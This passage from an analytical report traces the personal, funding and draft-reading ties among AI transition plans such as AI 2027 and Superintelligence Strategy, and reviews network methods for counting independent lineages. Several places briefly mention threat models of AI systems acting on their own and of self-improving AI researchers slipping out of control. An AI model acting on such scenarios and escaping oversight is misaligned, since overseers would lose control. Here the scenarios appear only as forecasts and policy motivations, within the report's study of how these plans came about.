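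*Superintelligence Strategy* most resembles a rival plan at its end, where Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that once deterrence has calmed the race, states could develop superintelligence through a slow recursion under multilateral supervision. *AI 2040*, published sixteen months later, recommends much the same thing. Hendrycks complained that *AI 2040* did not credit his idea of deterrence by sabotage, but his proposal for slow, supervised development is arguably closer to that plan than his deterrence idea is. Larsen linked to *Superintelligence Strategy* the day after *AI 2040* came out, so the later team knew of it.

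### RAND and its donors

RAND has advised the American government on nuclear strategy since the early Cold War. Mitre previously worked on defence strategy at the Pentagon and runs RAND's division for global and emerging risks. Predd is a senior engineer, according to The Trajectory's podcast episode *RAND’s Joel Predd*. Neither has a documented job at, or fellowship from, any organisation behind the thirteen plans.

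Their five problems are powerful new weapons, large shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability during a race. Only the danger of AI systems acting on their own comes directly from the AI safety literature. Someone who had studied nuclear weapons but didn't know that literature could have come up with the other four.

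Mitre (2025) drew on *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. *AI 2027* came out nine days later, and its plot depends on a very similar system. The timing makes direct copying unlikely in either direction, but the two groups were in contact. Matt Chessen of RAND and Mauricio Baker, a RAND fellow, had both reviewed *AI 2027*. Both groups could also have taken the idea from the companies. In October 2024 Amodei had described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

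Some of RAND's money comes from people who also fund AI safety. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Tallinn among the donors to RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. Tallinn therefore has documented ties to RAND's work on AGI, *Keep the Future Human*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, *AI 2040*.

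RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Its donor list dates from September 2025, so it doesn't prove who paid for a paper published in February 2025. But Open Philanthropy made grants to RAND in the spring of 2023, so the funding tie is older than the paper, even if the exact budget is unclear.

RAND's leaders also had relevant ties. Jason Matheny, its chief executive when the paper came out, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and later sat on Schmidt's commission. Jeff Alstott, who had testified about long-term AI risks in 2023, joined Mitre and Predd in presenting their work at Harvard, according to the Berkman Klein Center's event page, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Matheny and Alstott did not write the paper, so their jobs fall outside the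 strict count. But they were well placed to decide whether RAND should study AGI at all, which may matter more than anything they could have added to a draft.

RAND and the AI Futures Project also share a method. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. The AI Futures Project runs a similar role-playing game. RAND developed political war games in the 1950s and ran "Day After" exercises on nuclear and cyber crises in the 1990s. Kahn, who worked there, helped make the written scenario a standard planning tool. The *AI 2027* team used techniques that came from national security when they wrote a scenario and tested it with a game.

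AI Futures Project says Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. This link to RAND is too weak to count, because he could have earned that position without discussing AI with anyone there.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan's introduction carries the names of three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before publishing it, and governments seldom thank the people who read their drafts. The best documented tie to the thirteen plans is through one staff member.

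Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, according to a note on Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). He is usually described as the Action Plan's main staff drafter, though the plan does not credit him. In October 2024, while a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, Ball co-wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024) with Daniel Kokotajlo.

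Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and they still did. In private conversation they found that they agreed on much else, especially that the public knew too little about what the companies were building. They made four proposals:

- A company would announce when it first observed a major new capability, possibly through a government body that kept its name secret.
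- It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its argument for why its models are safe, with trade secrets removed. Regulators would not have to approve it.
- The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

They presented the proposals together in an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* later named both as advocates of transparency, when Ball was at the White House. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

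This is a strong tie by the standards of the sample, because co-authors have to agree on a text, while a draft reader can just send comments. It is also an early one, since the article came out six months before *AI 2027* and nine months before the Action Plan.

Kokotajlo seems to have had very little influence on the Action Plan through Ball. None of the four proposals became a requirement in it. The plan supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems and calls for government testing of advanced models for national-security risks, but Ball could have picked up those ideas almost anywhere. Ball and Kokotajlo had not agreed on a forecast either. They wrote that they were both deeply uncertain about how far AI would advance, so the article gives no reason to think that Ball took Kokotajlo's picture of an intelligence explosion into government.

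Ball is also a link to *AI as Normal Technology*, because he read a draft of it. The essay came out in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan, which has more in common with it than with anything by Kokotajlo. The Action Plan names slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck and encourages developers to release open models. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise stress that AI spreads slowly through the economy, and they oppose restricting access to it. Ball could have taken some of these ideas from their draft, but many economists and technology companies were saying similar things, and he may have already believed them.

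### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate there, as Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan became known for privacy research showing that people could be identified from supposedly anonymous data. Kapoor has studied errors in research that uses machine learning. Neither has a documented job at an organisation behind one of the other plans, and neither took part in a MATS, IAPS or Horizon programme.

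Their sources are different too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* relies on the economic historian Paul David, who explained why factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread through national economies. One note cites Bostrom and a 2023 OpenAI post on governing superintelligence as examples of the worldview the essay opposes. The same note cites a study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Both Ahmed and Ding read drafts of the essay.

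The sceptics' essay is less separate from the other plans once draft readers are counted. Its acknowledgments name 30 people who commented on it or took part in a workshop about it, excluding two thanked for editorial support. Three of the 30 also reviewed *AI 2027*, including Ajeya Cotra, who was at Open Philanthropy and had written its best-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI's 2023 plan each share only two named helpers with *AI 2027*, so by a simple count the sceptics' essay is more closely connected to it than either of those is.

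Nicholas Carlini, another draft reader, worked at Google DeepMind before he joined Anthropic in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently wanted comments from people who disagreed with them, as the *AI 2027* team did when it asked Gary Marcus. A reader shared by two plans is poor evidence that the plans share assumptions when the authors chose that reader as a critic.

Narayanan and Kapoor also share funders with their opponents. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, have both supported their research on testing AI agents, and OpenAI and Google have provided free use of their models. The agent research is separate from the essay, which came out of a workshop on AI and democratic freedoms at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Still, these grants count against treating Open Philanthropy's money as a sign of a shared outlook, because they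 supported two of the best-known critics of that outlook.

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton began public exchanges with the AI Futures Project soon after both documents appeared. Scott Alexander's reply for the project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, links to three debates: Kokotajlo with Narayanan, Kokotajlo with Kapoor, and Lifland with Kapoor. Alexander called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". He and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and they think the resulting systems would make most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant.

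Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander's reply mostly failed to address their argument. They had barely discussed self-improvement because they think the obstacles to powerful AI are largely outside the system, in institutions and in the slow process of learning from real use, and better code would not remove them. They also conceded that if they are wrong, they are likely to be wrong about the whole argument, because their assumptions support one another.

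That concession bears on whether the two groups' errors are independent. If self-improvement produces superintelligence in a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been badly wrong and Kokotajlo roughly right, and if outside bottlenecks prevent that, the reverse will be true. A single mistaken assumption is therefore unlikely to mislead both groups in the same direction on this question, however many readers they share.

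In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended a workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Carlini had brought the group together and written the first draft, which the others revised until they thought it represented their views.

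The five agree in the essay that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agree that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such AI that soon. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their estimates when *AI 2027* came out.

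The joint essay should count as one source, since its five authors negotiated a text that Carlini had drafted. But its conclusions deserve more weight than a statement by five colleagues, because some of the group had looked for disagreements and all of them had public reputations for disagreeing.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* thus have authors who later wrote an essay together and, according to Asterisk, were still working together on ways to measure which view is right. This collaboration can't have affected either document, since both came out before the workshop. It could have affected *AI 2040*, which was published eight months after the joint essay. The most likely influence is on *AI 2040*'s proposal that companies make their research public, since the joint essay warns against secrecy. However, Kokotajlo had already objected to secret AI development in his 2024 article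 with Ball, so he did not need to get the idea from Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Which layers connect them

| Document | Layers with a documented link to the MIRI, AI Futures or company plans | Layers without one | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Draft reading (*AI 2027*, *AI 2040*); funding, through CAIS; employment, through Schmidt at Google | Training, co-authorship | Strong for draft reading, weak for employment |
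| RAND's paper | Funding; draft reading, through Mitre and Predd's colleagues | Employment, training, co-authorship | Strong for RAND as an institution, moderate for the paper |
| AI Action Plan | Co-authorship, through Ball and Kokotajlo | Employment, training, funding, draft reading | Strong for the article, weak for any effect on the plan |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Draft reading (*AI 2027*); funding; co-authorship from November 2025 | Employment, training | Strong for contact, very weak for shared premises |

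Training is the only layer that connects none of the four plans. The fellowships are meant mainly for newcomers, and Schmidt, Mitre and Narayanan were all well established before MATS or IAPS existed. An empty cell for the Action Plan is weaker evidence that no link exists than an empty cell for *AI as Normal Technology*, because the White House did not publish a list of readers.

### Separate traditions or a borrowed picture

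The security plans could have come from a separate tradition whose writers met AI safety writers later, or their authors could have taken their picture of superintelligence from AI safety and added a security policy to it. We would expect the ties in the table either way, so they can't show which happened. More useful evidence would be what the authors wrote before their contact with AI safety writers, and which parts of the later plans would be missing without that contact.

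The evidence suggests that *Superintelligence Strategy* borrowed at least its account of the threat from AI safety. Schmidt's commission had three years and a large staff, and its final report was mostly about competing with China. Four years later, he and Hendrycks, who had spent his career on AI safety, co-wrote a plan that treats uncontrolled AI self-improvement as a reason for states to sabotage each other's data centres. The plan's references fit this account. It cites scholars of war on how states behave, but relies largely on Hendrycks, Turing, Good and leading AI researchers for what AI might do.

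One of the plan's ideas, a population of AI researchers that slips out of control while improving itself, had been in AI safety writing for years. It most likely reached the plan through Hendrycks, since a general rise in concern about AI would not explain such a specific idea. That rise may still explain Schmidt's change of subject. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people who had never read an AI safety paper began to take superintelligence more seriously, and Schmidt knew the industry well enough to form his own opinion.

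The remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* is more likely to have originated outside AI safety. Deterrence, non-proliferation and competition with rivals all come from Cold War strategy, as the paper acknowledges. It rejects MIRI's halt on the grounds that a treaty without the threat of force would fail, and Aschenbrenner's national project on the grounds that China would not wait for it to succeed. AI safety writers have since borrowed from Cold War strategy too. The "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040* descends from nuclear doctrine, whether or not it came through Hendrycks.

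It is harder to tell whether RAND's work came from a tradition separate from AI safety. Four of Mitre and Predd's five problems fit that account, and an announcement of their Harvard talk stressed how uncertain the arrival of AGI was, in contrast to the confident warnings in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But RAND began its AGI initiative with support from donors who already worried about the subject, under a chief executive who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The donors may have influenced which question RAND studied but not the answer it reached. If so, a reader could reasonably treat RAND's analysis of a weapons race as independent, while giving much less weight to the fact that RAND takes AGI seriously.

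The Action Plan does not rest on a forecast of superintelligence, so it is not evidence for or against that forecast, and the problem of shared ties hardly arises. *AI as Normal Technology* does count against the forecast, and its ties to the AI Futures Project are no reason to discount that. Shared readers and funders make agreement weaker evidence, because one side may have persuaded the other or a funder may have selected both. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, had the same kind of contact and still rejected the forecast.

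## How earlier studies have measured shared origins

Tracing ties by hand is practical for thirteen plans, but not for a whole research field. For larger groups, researchers use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publication records, and network analysis, which turns records such as author lists into links and measures their pattern. Two groups have recently used co-authorship to study AI safety in this way. Climate scientists have worked on similar problems using computer code, and economists have used acknowledgments. Their methods are closer to what is needed to count lineages among the plans.

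### Who writes papers with whom

AI ethics, a neighbouring and sometimes rival field to AI safety, concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as bias and surveillance. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Keyword matching alone had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

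Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper "safety" if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, "ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers. Their network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They calculated that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side.

However, just over half of those 4,564 authors have mixed records, and the 83.1% figure seems to exclude them. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. Those rates imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two fields. Collaborations within a field would then make up 4.9 of every 5.9, or 83.1%, but only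 if the calculation ignores every link to a mixed author.

People who publish only on safety seldom write with people who publish only on ethics, but the largest group publishes on both. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because if the authors who publish in only one field had paired up at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. The test for counting a paper in both fields is loose. "AI transparency" is on the list of safety terms and "transparency" is on the list of ethics terms, so a single phrase can put a paper in both.

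Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. Their results table gives the figure for authors instead, showing that 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher run through the best-connected 5% of authors. The abstract they published in the conference proceedings in July 2026 still attributes the figure to papers.

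As a check, they also shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors and measured again. The top 5% of authors still accounted for 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors with many co-authors, whatever they work on, and the divide between the fields adds less than two percentage points.

The results on distance are also modest. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15% of ethics–ethics pairs could do so, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the difference between same-side and opposite-side pairs was one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

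Most of the thirteen plans would fall on the safety side of this divide, so the study can't show how closely they are related to each other. That would require a network of connections within AI safety.

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship among 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Chains of co-authors connected more than 95% of the authors to one another, and 95.6% of the institutions were connected in the same way.

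The students concluded that a small group of people with several affiliations connected much of the network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most of these authors had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. One person can connect several companies, as Jan Leike has by working at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

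Part of this result follows from how the measure works. An author with one paper in the corpus can't be a bridge, because that paper already links all of their co-authors to one another. That author also has only one paper on which to list an affiliation. People with many papers are therefore more likely both to be bridges and to have several affiliations, even if changing jobs has no effect. A fairer test would compare people with the same number of papers.

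Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers in the corpus than any other institutions, but they ranked well below elite universities on a measure of links to other well-connected institutions. The students described the three companies as insular. They saw AI safety as more like a trading zone than a unified field, with organisations exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy.

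This insularity is a reason not to rely on co-authorship when comparing the companies' plans. If a company's researchers write mostly with their own colleagues, two companies will look separate in a co-authorship network even when one hired its leaders from the other. The employment histories of Anthropic's founders are a much more reliable guide to the company's origins in OpenAI than the founders' recent papers.

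### How the choice of records affects the result

Commenters on the Columbia study doubted that 200 papers could represent the field. The students had picked the papers by hand. They started with landmark papers, then found others through X, two forums where safety researchers post (LessWrong and the Alignment Forum), and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four expert reading lists. One list was the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, so he helped define the field in which the students looked for connections. He also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, one of the rival plans.

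One commenter noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the output of similar fellowship programmes would bring the corpus to 400 or 500. The mentors in these programmes come from other institutions, which might explain why universities looked so central.

The students accepted that the centrality of universities could be an artefact, because a fellow may list a graduate programme as an affiliation even if they did the work in a setting closer to industry. They promised to check how many of the people with several affiliations were mentors or fellows. They also agreed to compare their results eventually with a larger, less selective corpus, but said they had avoided keywords for fear of distorting a fragmented field. Roytburg and Miller's false positives suggest that this worry was reasonable, though their second filter shows a way to address it.

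The search method may also have exaggerated how connected the field is. Following prominent researchers from paper to paper tends to turn up people who have worked with them and miss groups that have not. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted before peer review) partly for this reason. To find all the relevant ones, they would have had to search through the network itself, so the links between researchers would have determined which papers were included. But leaving out preprints also excludes much work on AI safety that never appears at a conference.

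Another commenter suggested using citations. About 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper in the corpus that Amodei co-wrote, so citations would give a far larger population than the hand-picked canon. The students answered that they couldn't find a convincing way to compare citations to old and new work in such a fast-moving field, and that a citation is more ambiguous than co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations for similar reasons. The plans support their decision, because *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects Aschenbrenner's strategy and a citation count would treat that rejection as a link like any other.

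Event logs are another possible source, and they depend even more on who compiles them. One public timeline of AI safety lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, grants and publications. It has nine events for 2005 to 2013 but 82, not counting grants, for the two and a half years from January 2024. The field grew, but the compiler warns that these counts reflect how much detail went into the table rather than how much happened. The compiler could use live web pages for recent years but relied mainly on retrospectives for the early ones. Counts of ties between the plans have the same weakness, because some authors name many more helpers than others.

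The timeline also has no separate column for grant recipients and names them only in written descriptions. Its charts can therefore trace money from a funder to a research topic, but they can't show which organisations shared a funder. That information is needed to judge how independent the plans are.

### Tracing inheritance in climate models

Climate science is a closer precedent, because its researchers have to decide how much weight to give sources that share origins. They often project future warming by averaging the results of many computer models. A simple average treats each model as independent, but modelling centres frequently copy another centre's code, change parts of it and rename the result. Equal weights can then over-represent some codes and under-represent others, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

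Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, built a family tree of 167 climate models. They used published papers, model descriptions and modelling centres' websites, because much of the code is private. The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in 15 countries but belonged to only 14 families, each descended from one early model.

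The number of families depends on judgment. Kuma (2023), presenting the work a year later, counted 12 main families. In the earlier manuscript, the team had split one very large family into two because its branches separated in the 1980s, although they shared an ancestor. The team had also assigned each model to a family by its atmospheric code, although a model may take its ocean code from a different source. They chose the atmosphere because it causes most of the disagreement about future warming. An analyst of AI transition plans faces the same choice, since a plan can take its forecast from one group and its remedy from another.

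The three largest families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, a recent round of an international comparison project, up from about half in each of the two earlier rounds that the team examined. Availability seems to explain their size better than quality does. The largest family grew from a model with public source code, and the second largest from one that its owners licensed widely across Europe, while models with private code mostly stayed at the centres that wrote them. Published forecasts of AI progress have the same advantage over private ones because anyone can build on them, so many plans can rely on them whether or not they are the most accurate.

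Kuma and colleagues then tested whether ancestry affected the models' average climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. With every model run weighted equally, the average was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in the previous round, CMIP5. They then gave each founding model the same weight and divided it among that model's descendants, so that a family of 20 counted no more than a family of two. The difference fell to 0.06°C.

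That figure comes from the manuscript. The correction appears smaller in the published paper, as summarized by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a regional climate service in Canada. The consortium puts the reduction in the CMIP6 average at about 0.25°C and describes the change in the CMIP5 average as negligible, which would close only about half of the gap. Even so, much of what looked like a new finding across many models came from a few families with many models in the set.

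The manuscript also compares several ways of grouping the models. The figures below show how much the two rounds differed on climate feedbacks, the processes that strengthen or weaken warming.

| What gets equal weight | Average difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6 (milliwatts per square metre per degree) |
|---|---|
| Each model run | 67 |
| Each model | 56 |
| Each founding model, shared among its descendants | 37 |
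| Each family | 37 |
| Each country | 82 |
| Each institute | 92 |

Grouping models by institute made the two rounds look less alike than leaving them ungrouped. An institute may run models from different families, and models from one family may run at institutes on different continents. If the same is true of transition plans, grouping the thirteen plans by publishing organisation could be worse than treating them all as independent. It would separate *A Narrow Path* from *AI 2027*, for example, even though Tolga Bilge worked on both.

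However, a smaller difference between the rounds doesn't prove that a weighting method is right. Scientists improved their models between rounds, which may be a good reason for the results to differ. The family-tree weights also increased the difference in another quantity, the initial heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide, from 114 to 186 milliwatts per square metre.

Models from the same family did not always give similar results. The six CMIP6 models descended from Britain's Hadley Centre had very similar feedbacks, and all six were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than average. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models in that analysis, were spread widely around the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium attributes this variation to tuning, in which each centre adjusts the settings of shared code to suit the rest of its own model. Counting a large, varied family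 as a single model could therefore discard real differences. The AI Futures Project and MIRI may be a comparable case, since they share people and much of their picture of the danger but have adapted it to different policies.

Another method groups models by their results instead of their ancestry. Pennell and Reichler used it in 2011 and estimated that 24 models carried about as much information as eight. Kuma and colleagues point out that two models may give similar results because they share code or because both are right. They also describe an experiment by Remmers and colleagues, who generated a set of river and rainfall models with known ancestry and tried to work it out from the results alone, but could not recover the complete family tree. Tracing ancestry from the prose of essays about superintelligence is unlikely to be easier. Similar wording can suggest where to look for a common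 origin, but researchers still have to find the link.

Climate policy research has a problem that resembles that of the transition plans even more closely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects scenarios for cutting emissions, and some models and studies supply many more of them than others. According to *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025), the usual correction of giving overrepresented groups less weight does not work here. A pollster who has interviewed too many pensioners can reduce their weight because the census shows how many there are, but nobody can say what population the scenarios should represent. It could be all published scenarios or all plausible ones, including those that nobody has modelled.

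There is no census of transition plans either. An analyst can correct for shared authors among the thirteen plans, but can't say whether the sample contains too many proposals for a halt, because there is no true proportion to compare it with.

The same study found that the right correction depended on the question. The typical cut in fossil fuels depended mostly on which models were represented, while the year emissions reached net zero depended on both the models and the studies. Transition plans could likewise have a different number of independent sources on when superintelligence might arrive than on whether a treaty would work.

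### People who are thanked but never sign

Family trees and author lists leave out people who only give advice. For *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, Rose and Georg (2021) looked for these people in the acknowledgments of papers that six finance journals published between 1997 and 2011. Of 6,597 papers, 5,784 thanked a commenter or mentioned a seminar or conference. The average paper with such acknowledgments had about two authors and thanked about eight people by name.

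The dataset contains 14,787 researchers, 56% of whom appear only as commenters and would have been missed by author lists. The economist Lars Peter Hansen, a Nobel laureate, was thanked in more than 20 of the papers but wrote none of them. Similarly, Holden Karnofsky wrote none of the thirteen transition plans, but three sets of authors thank him.

Acknowledgements also connected people who were not connected through co-authorship. The table compares the two finance networks for 2009 to 2011 with the Columbia network for AI safety.

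| Network | People | Share in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, co-authorship | 3,213 | 20% |
| Finance, acknowledgments | 7,186 | 96% |
| AI safety, co-authorship | 1,815 | Over 95% |

Longer author lists probably explain much of why AI safety researchers look far more connected by co-authorship than finance researchers do. Papers in the Columbia corpus average at least nine authors, compared with two in finance, and each paper links all of its authors to one another. Long acknowledgments have the same effect. Once the lists are long enough, nearly everyone ends up in one connected component, so the number of components is close to one however varied people's views are. A useful count of lineages must also consider how strong the links are.

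Rose and Georg checked whether acknowledgments contained any information that author lists lacked. They tried to predict how much each researcher would publish over the next three years. Compared with a basic forecast, co-author network data reduced the error by 10%, acknowledgment network data by 12.5%, and both together by 15%. The two kinds of record therefore overlap a good deal, but each adds information the other lacks.

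Part of the overlap comes from authors asking people they already know for feedback. Where Rose and Georg could check, 61% of papers thanked a colleague from an author's own institution, and 62% thanked someone who had thanked one of the authors in a paper of their own. The double counting that arose with Kokotajlo's former OpenAI colleagues is therefore probably common.

Authors can also manipulate acknowledgments. They might thank a famous economist to impress readers, or name someone to try to influence the editor's choice of referees. Rose and Georg regard this as the main threat to their data, although they present evidence that it is not common. They removed the journals' managing editors from the lists because the vast majority of papers thank the editor, so those thanks don't show who shaped the ideas. People who write transition plans have no referees to please, but they may well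 want politicians and journalists to see that respected people have read the draft.

Women appeared in the acknowledgements of about 19% fewer papers than men with similar experience and publication records. Rose and Georg could not tell whether authors asked women less often, credited them less often, or found them less willing to comment.

### Plans that citation databases miss

None of these researchers measured ties between whole transition plans. Their networks link researchers, papers, institutions or computer models, and two researchers can have a strong tie unrelated to either one's plan. For example, two people who wrote a paper on image recognition together in 2018 would be linked in a co-authorship network, but that link would be very weak evidence that one got his view of arms control from the other.

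The available databases would not help much with these plans. Roytburg and Miller drew their papers from two catalogues of computer science research and say they left out journals, preprints and industry reports. Only three of the thirteen plans resemble ordinary research papers: MIRI's draft treaty, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Google DeepMind's plan. Even these would be missing, because they came out as reports or preprints. The other ten plans are one book and a mix of nine essays, websites and company posts. Roytburg and Miller cite the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to explain what people on the safety side believe, but their network doesn't include it.

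Essays and websites also tend to cite other work through hyperlinks, which standard citation databases do not collect. A program could gather the links, but it would miss the book's printed notes and any source that an author mentions only by name. Websites can also change after publication. For instance, the footnote that the AI Futures Project promised Hendrycks would add a citation that *AI 2040* lacked at first.

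Databases cover draft readers even less well than they cover plans. Rose and Georg searched Scopus, a large commercial index of academic work, for the researchers in their study. They found every author but could not match about 22% of the people thanked, some of whom had never published in a journal or book that Scopus covers. They were studying an established academic field and had already left out anyone the acknowledgments identified as a non-academic. The people who helped with the transition plans include bloggers, forecasters, company executives and nonprofit staff, so the share without a record is probably higher.

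Even when records exist, it can be hard to tell which names belong to the same person. Rose and Georg had to match 18,949 versions of names to 14,787 people by hand, partly because of typing errors and missing initials. The same problem arises with only thirteen plans. *A Narrow Path* lists Dave Kasten as an author, and *AI 2027* thanks David Kasten as a reviewer. A program looking for exact matches would treat him as two people and miss one of the few direct ties between a plan for a halt and the AI Futures Project.

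## Counting the independent lineages: method and worked example

Citation databases miss most of the plans, so counting their lineages means collecting the data by hand. This example uses the acknowledgments in *AI 2027* (79 names), *Situational Awareness* (9), OpenAI's 2023 plan (10) and *Keep the Future Human* (10). These four lists are enough to show the whole calculation and short enough for a reader to check it with a calculator.

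The procedure is as follows:

1. List the people tied to each plan, with a separate list for each layer.
2. Work out which names belong to the same person.
3. Build a two-mode network, in which every link runs between a plan and a person.
4. Decide how much each link should count.
5. Project the network onto the plans, so that two plans are linked if they share people.
6. Look for components and communities among the plans.
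7. Calculate the effective number of lineages, which is the number of fully independent plans that would carry as much diversity.
8. Repeat the calculation with other layers, other weights and different guesses about who is missing.

### From thank-you lists to a network

The analyst first has to decide who belongs on a list. Aschenbrenner thanks 11 people by name, but one helped with graphics and another with publishing. Neither job offers much chance to change a forecast, so the count here is nine. For the same reason, two people Aguirre thanks for help with references and diagrams are left out. Adding the authors would change nothing, because no author of one of the four plans is thanked by name in another.

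Draft reading is the natural layer to start with because three of these plans have only one named author, which makes co-authorship nearly useless. Petrovich (2022), in *Acknowledgments-based networks for mapping the social structure of research fields*, used acknowledgments to study analytic philosophy because co-authorship reveals little about the humanities, where most people write alone. He also noted that, unlike co-authorship, an acknowledgment can name someone who doesn't know about it, and the link runs only from the author to the person thanked.

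Two people on the same list may therefore never have met. Linking the plans is safer than linking every pair of readers, which would produce 3,081 links from the *AI 2027* list alone, most of them probably between strangers.

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built two versions of each network because it wasn't always clear whether similar names belonged to the same person. One version identified scientists by surname and first initial, which sometimes merges two people. The other used all their initials, which sometimes splits one person in two. For MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, the first version had about 1.09 million authors and the second had 1.52 million, so the true number probably lies between them.

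Newman's looser method would make one mistake with the four lists. It would treat Kyle Scott, who reviewed *AI 2027*, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who reviewed OpenAI's plan, as the same K. Scott. The two plans would then seem to share three readers instead of two. Matching full names avoids this error, though elsewhere in the sample it would count Dave Kasten and David Kasten as two people.

Once the names are settled, the two-mode network is just a grid. Each plan has a row, each of the 104 people has a column, and a cell contains 1 if the plan thanks that person and 0 if it doesn't. To project the grid onto the plans, the analyst compares two rows at a time and counts the columns in which both have a 1. (In matrix terms, this multiplies the grid by its transpose.)

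| | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* | OpenAI (2023) | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 79 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI (2023) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each number on the diagonal is the length of one list. The numbers off the diagonal (2, 2 and 1) count the names that each pair of lists shares, and the rest of the calculation depends on them. The shared names are Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Helen Toner.

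### How much each link should count

Newman argued that two people who wrote a paper alone probably know each other better than two people on a paper with 50 authors. He therefore had a paper with n authors add 1/(n − 1) to the link between any two of them. If w is the strength of the link between two scientists, then

w = Σ 1/(nₖ − 1),

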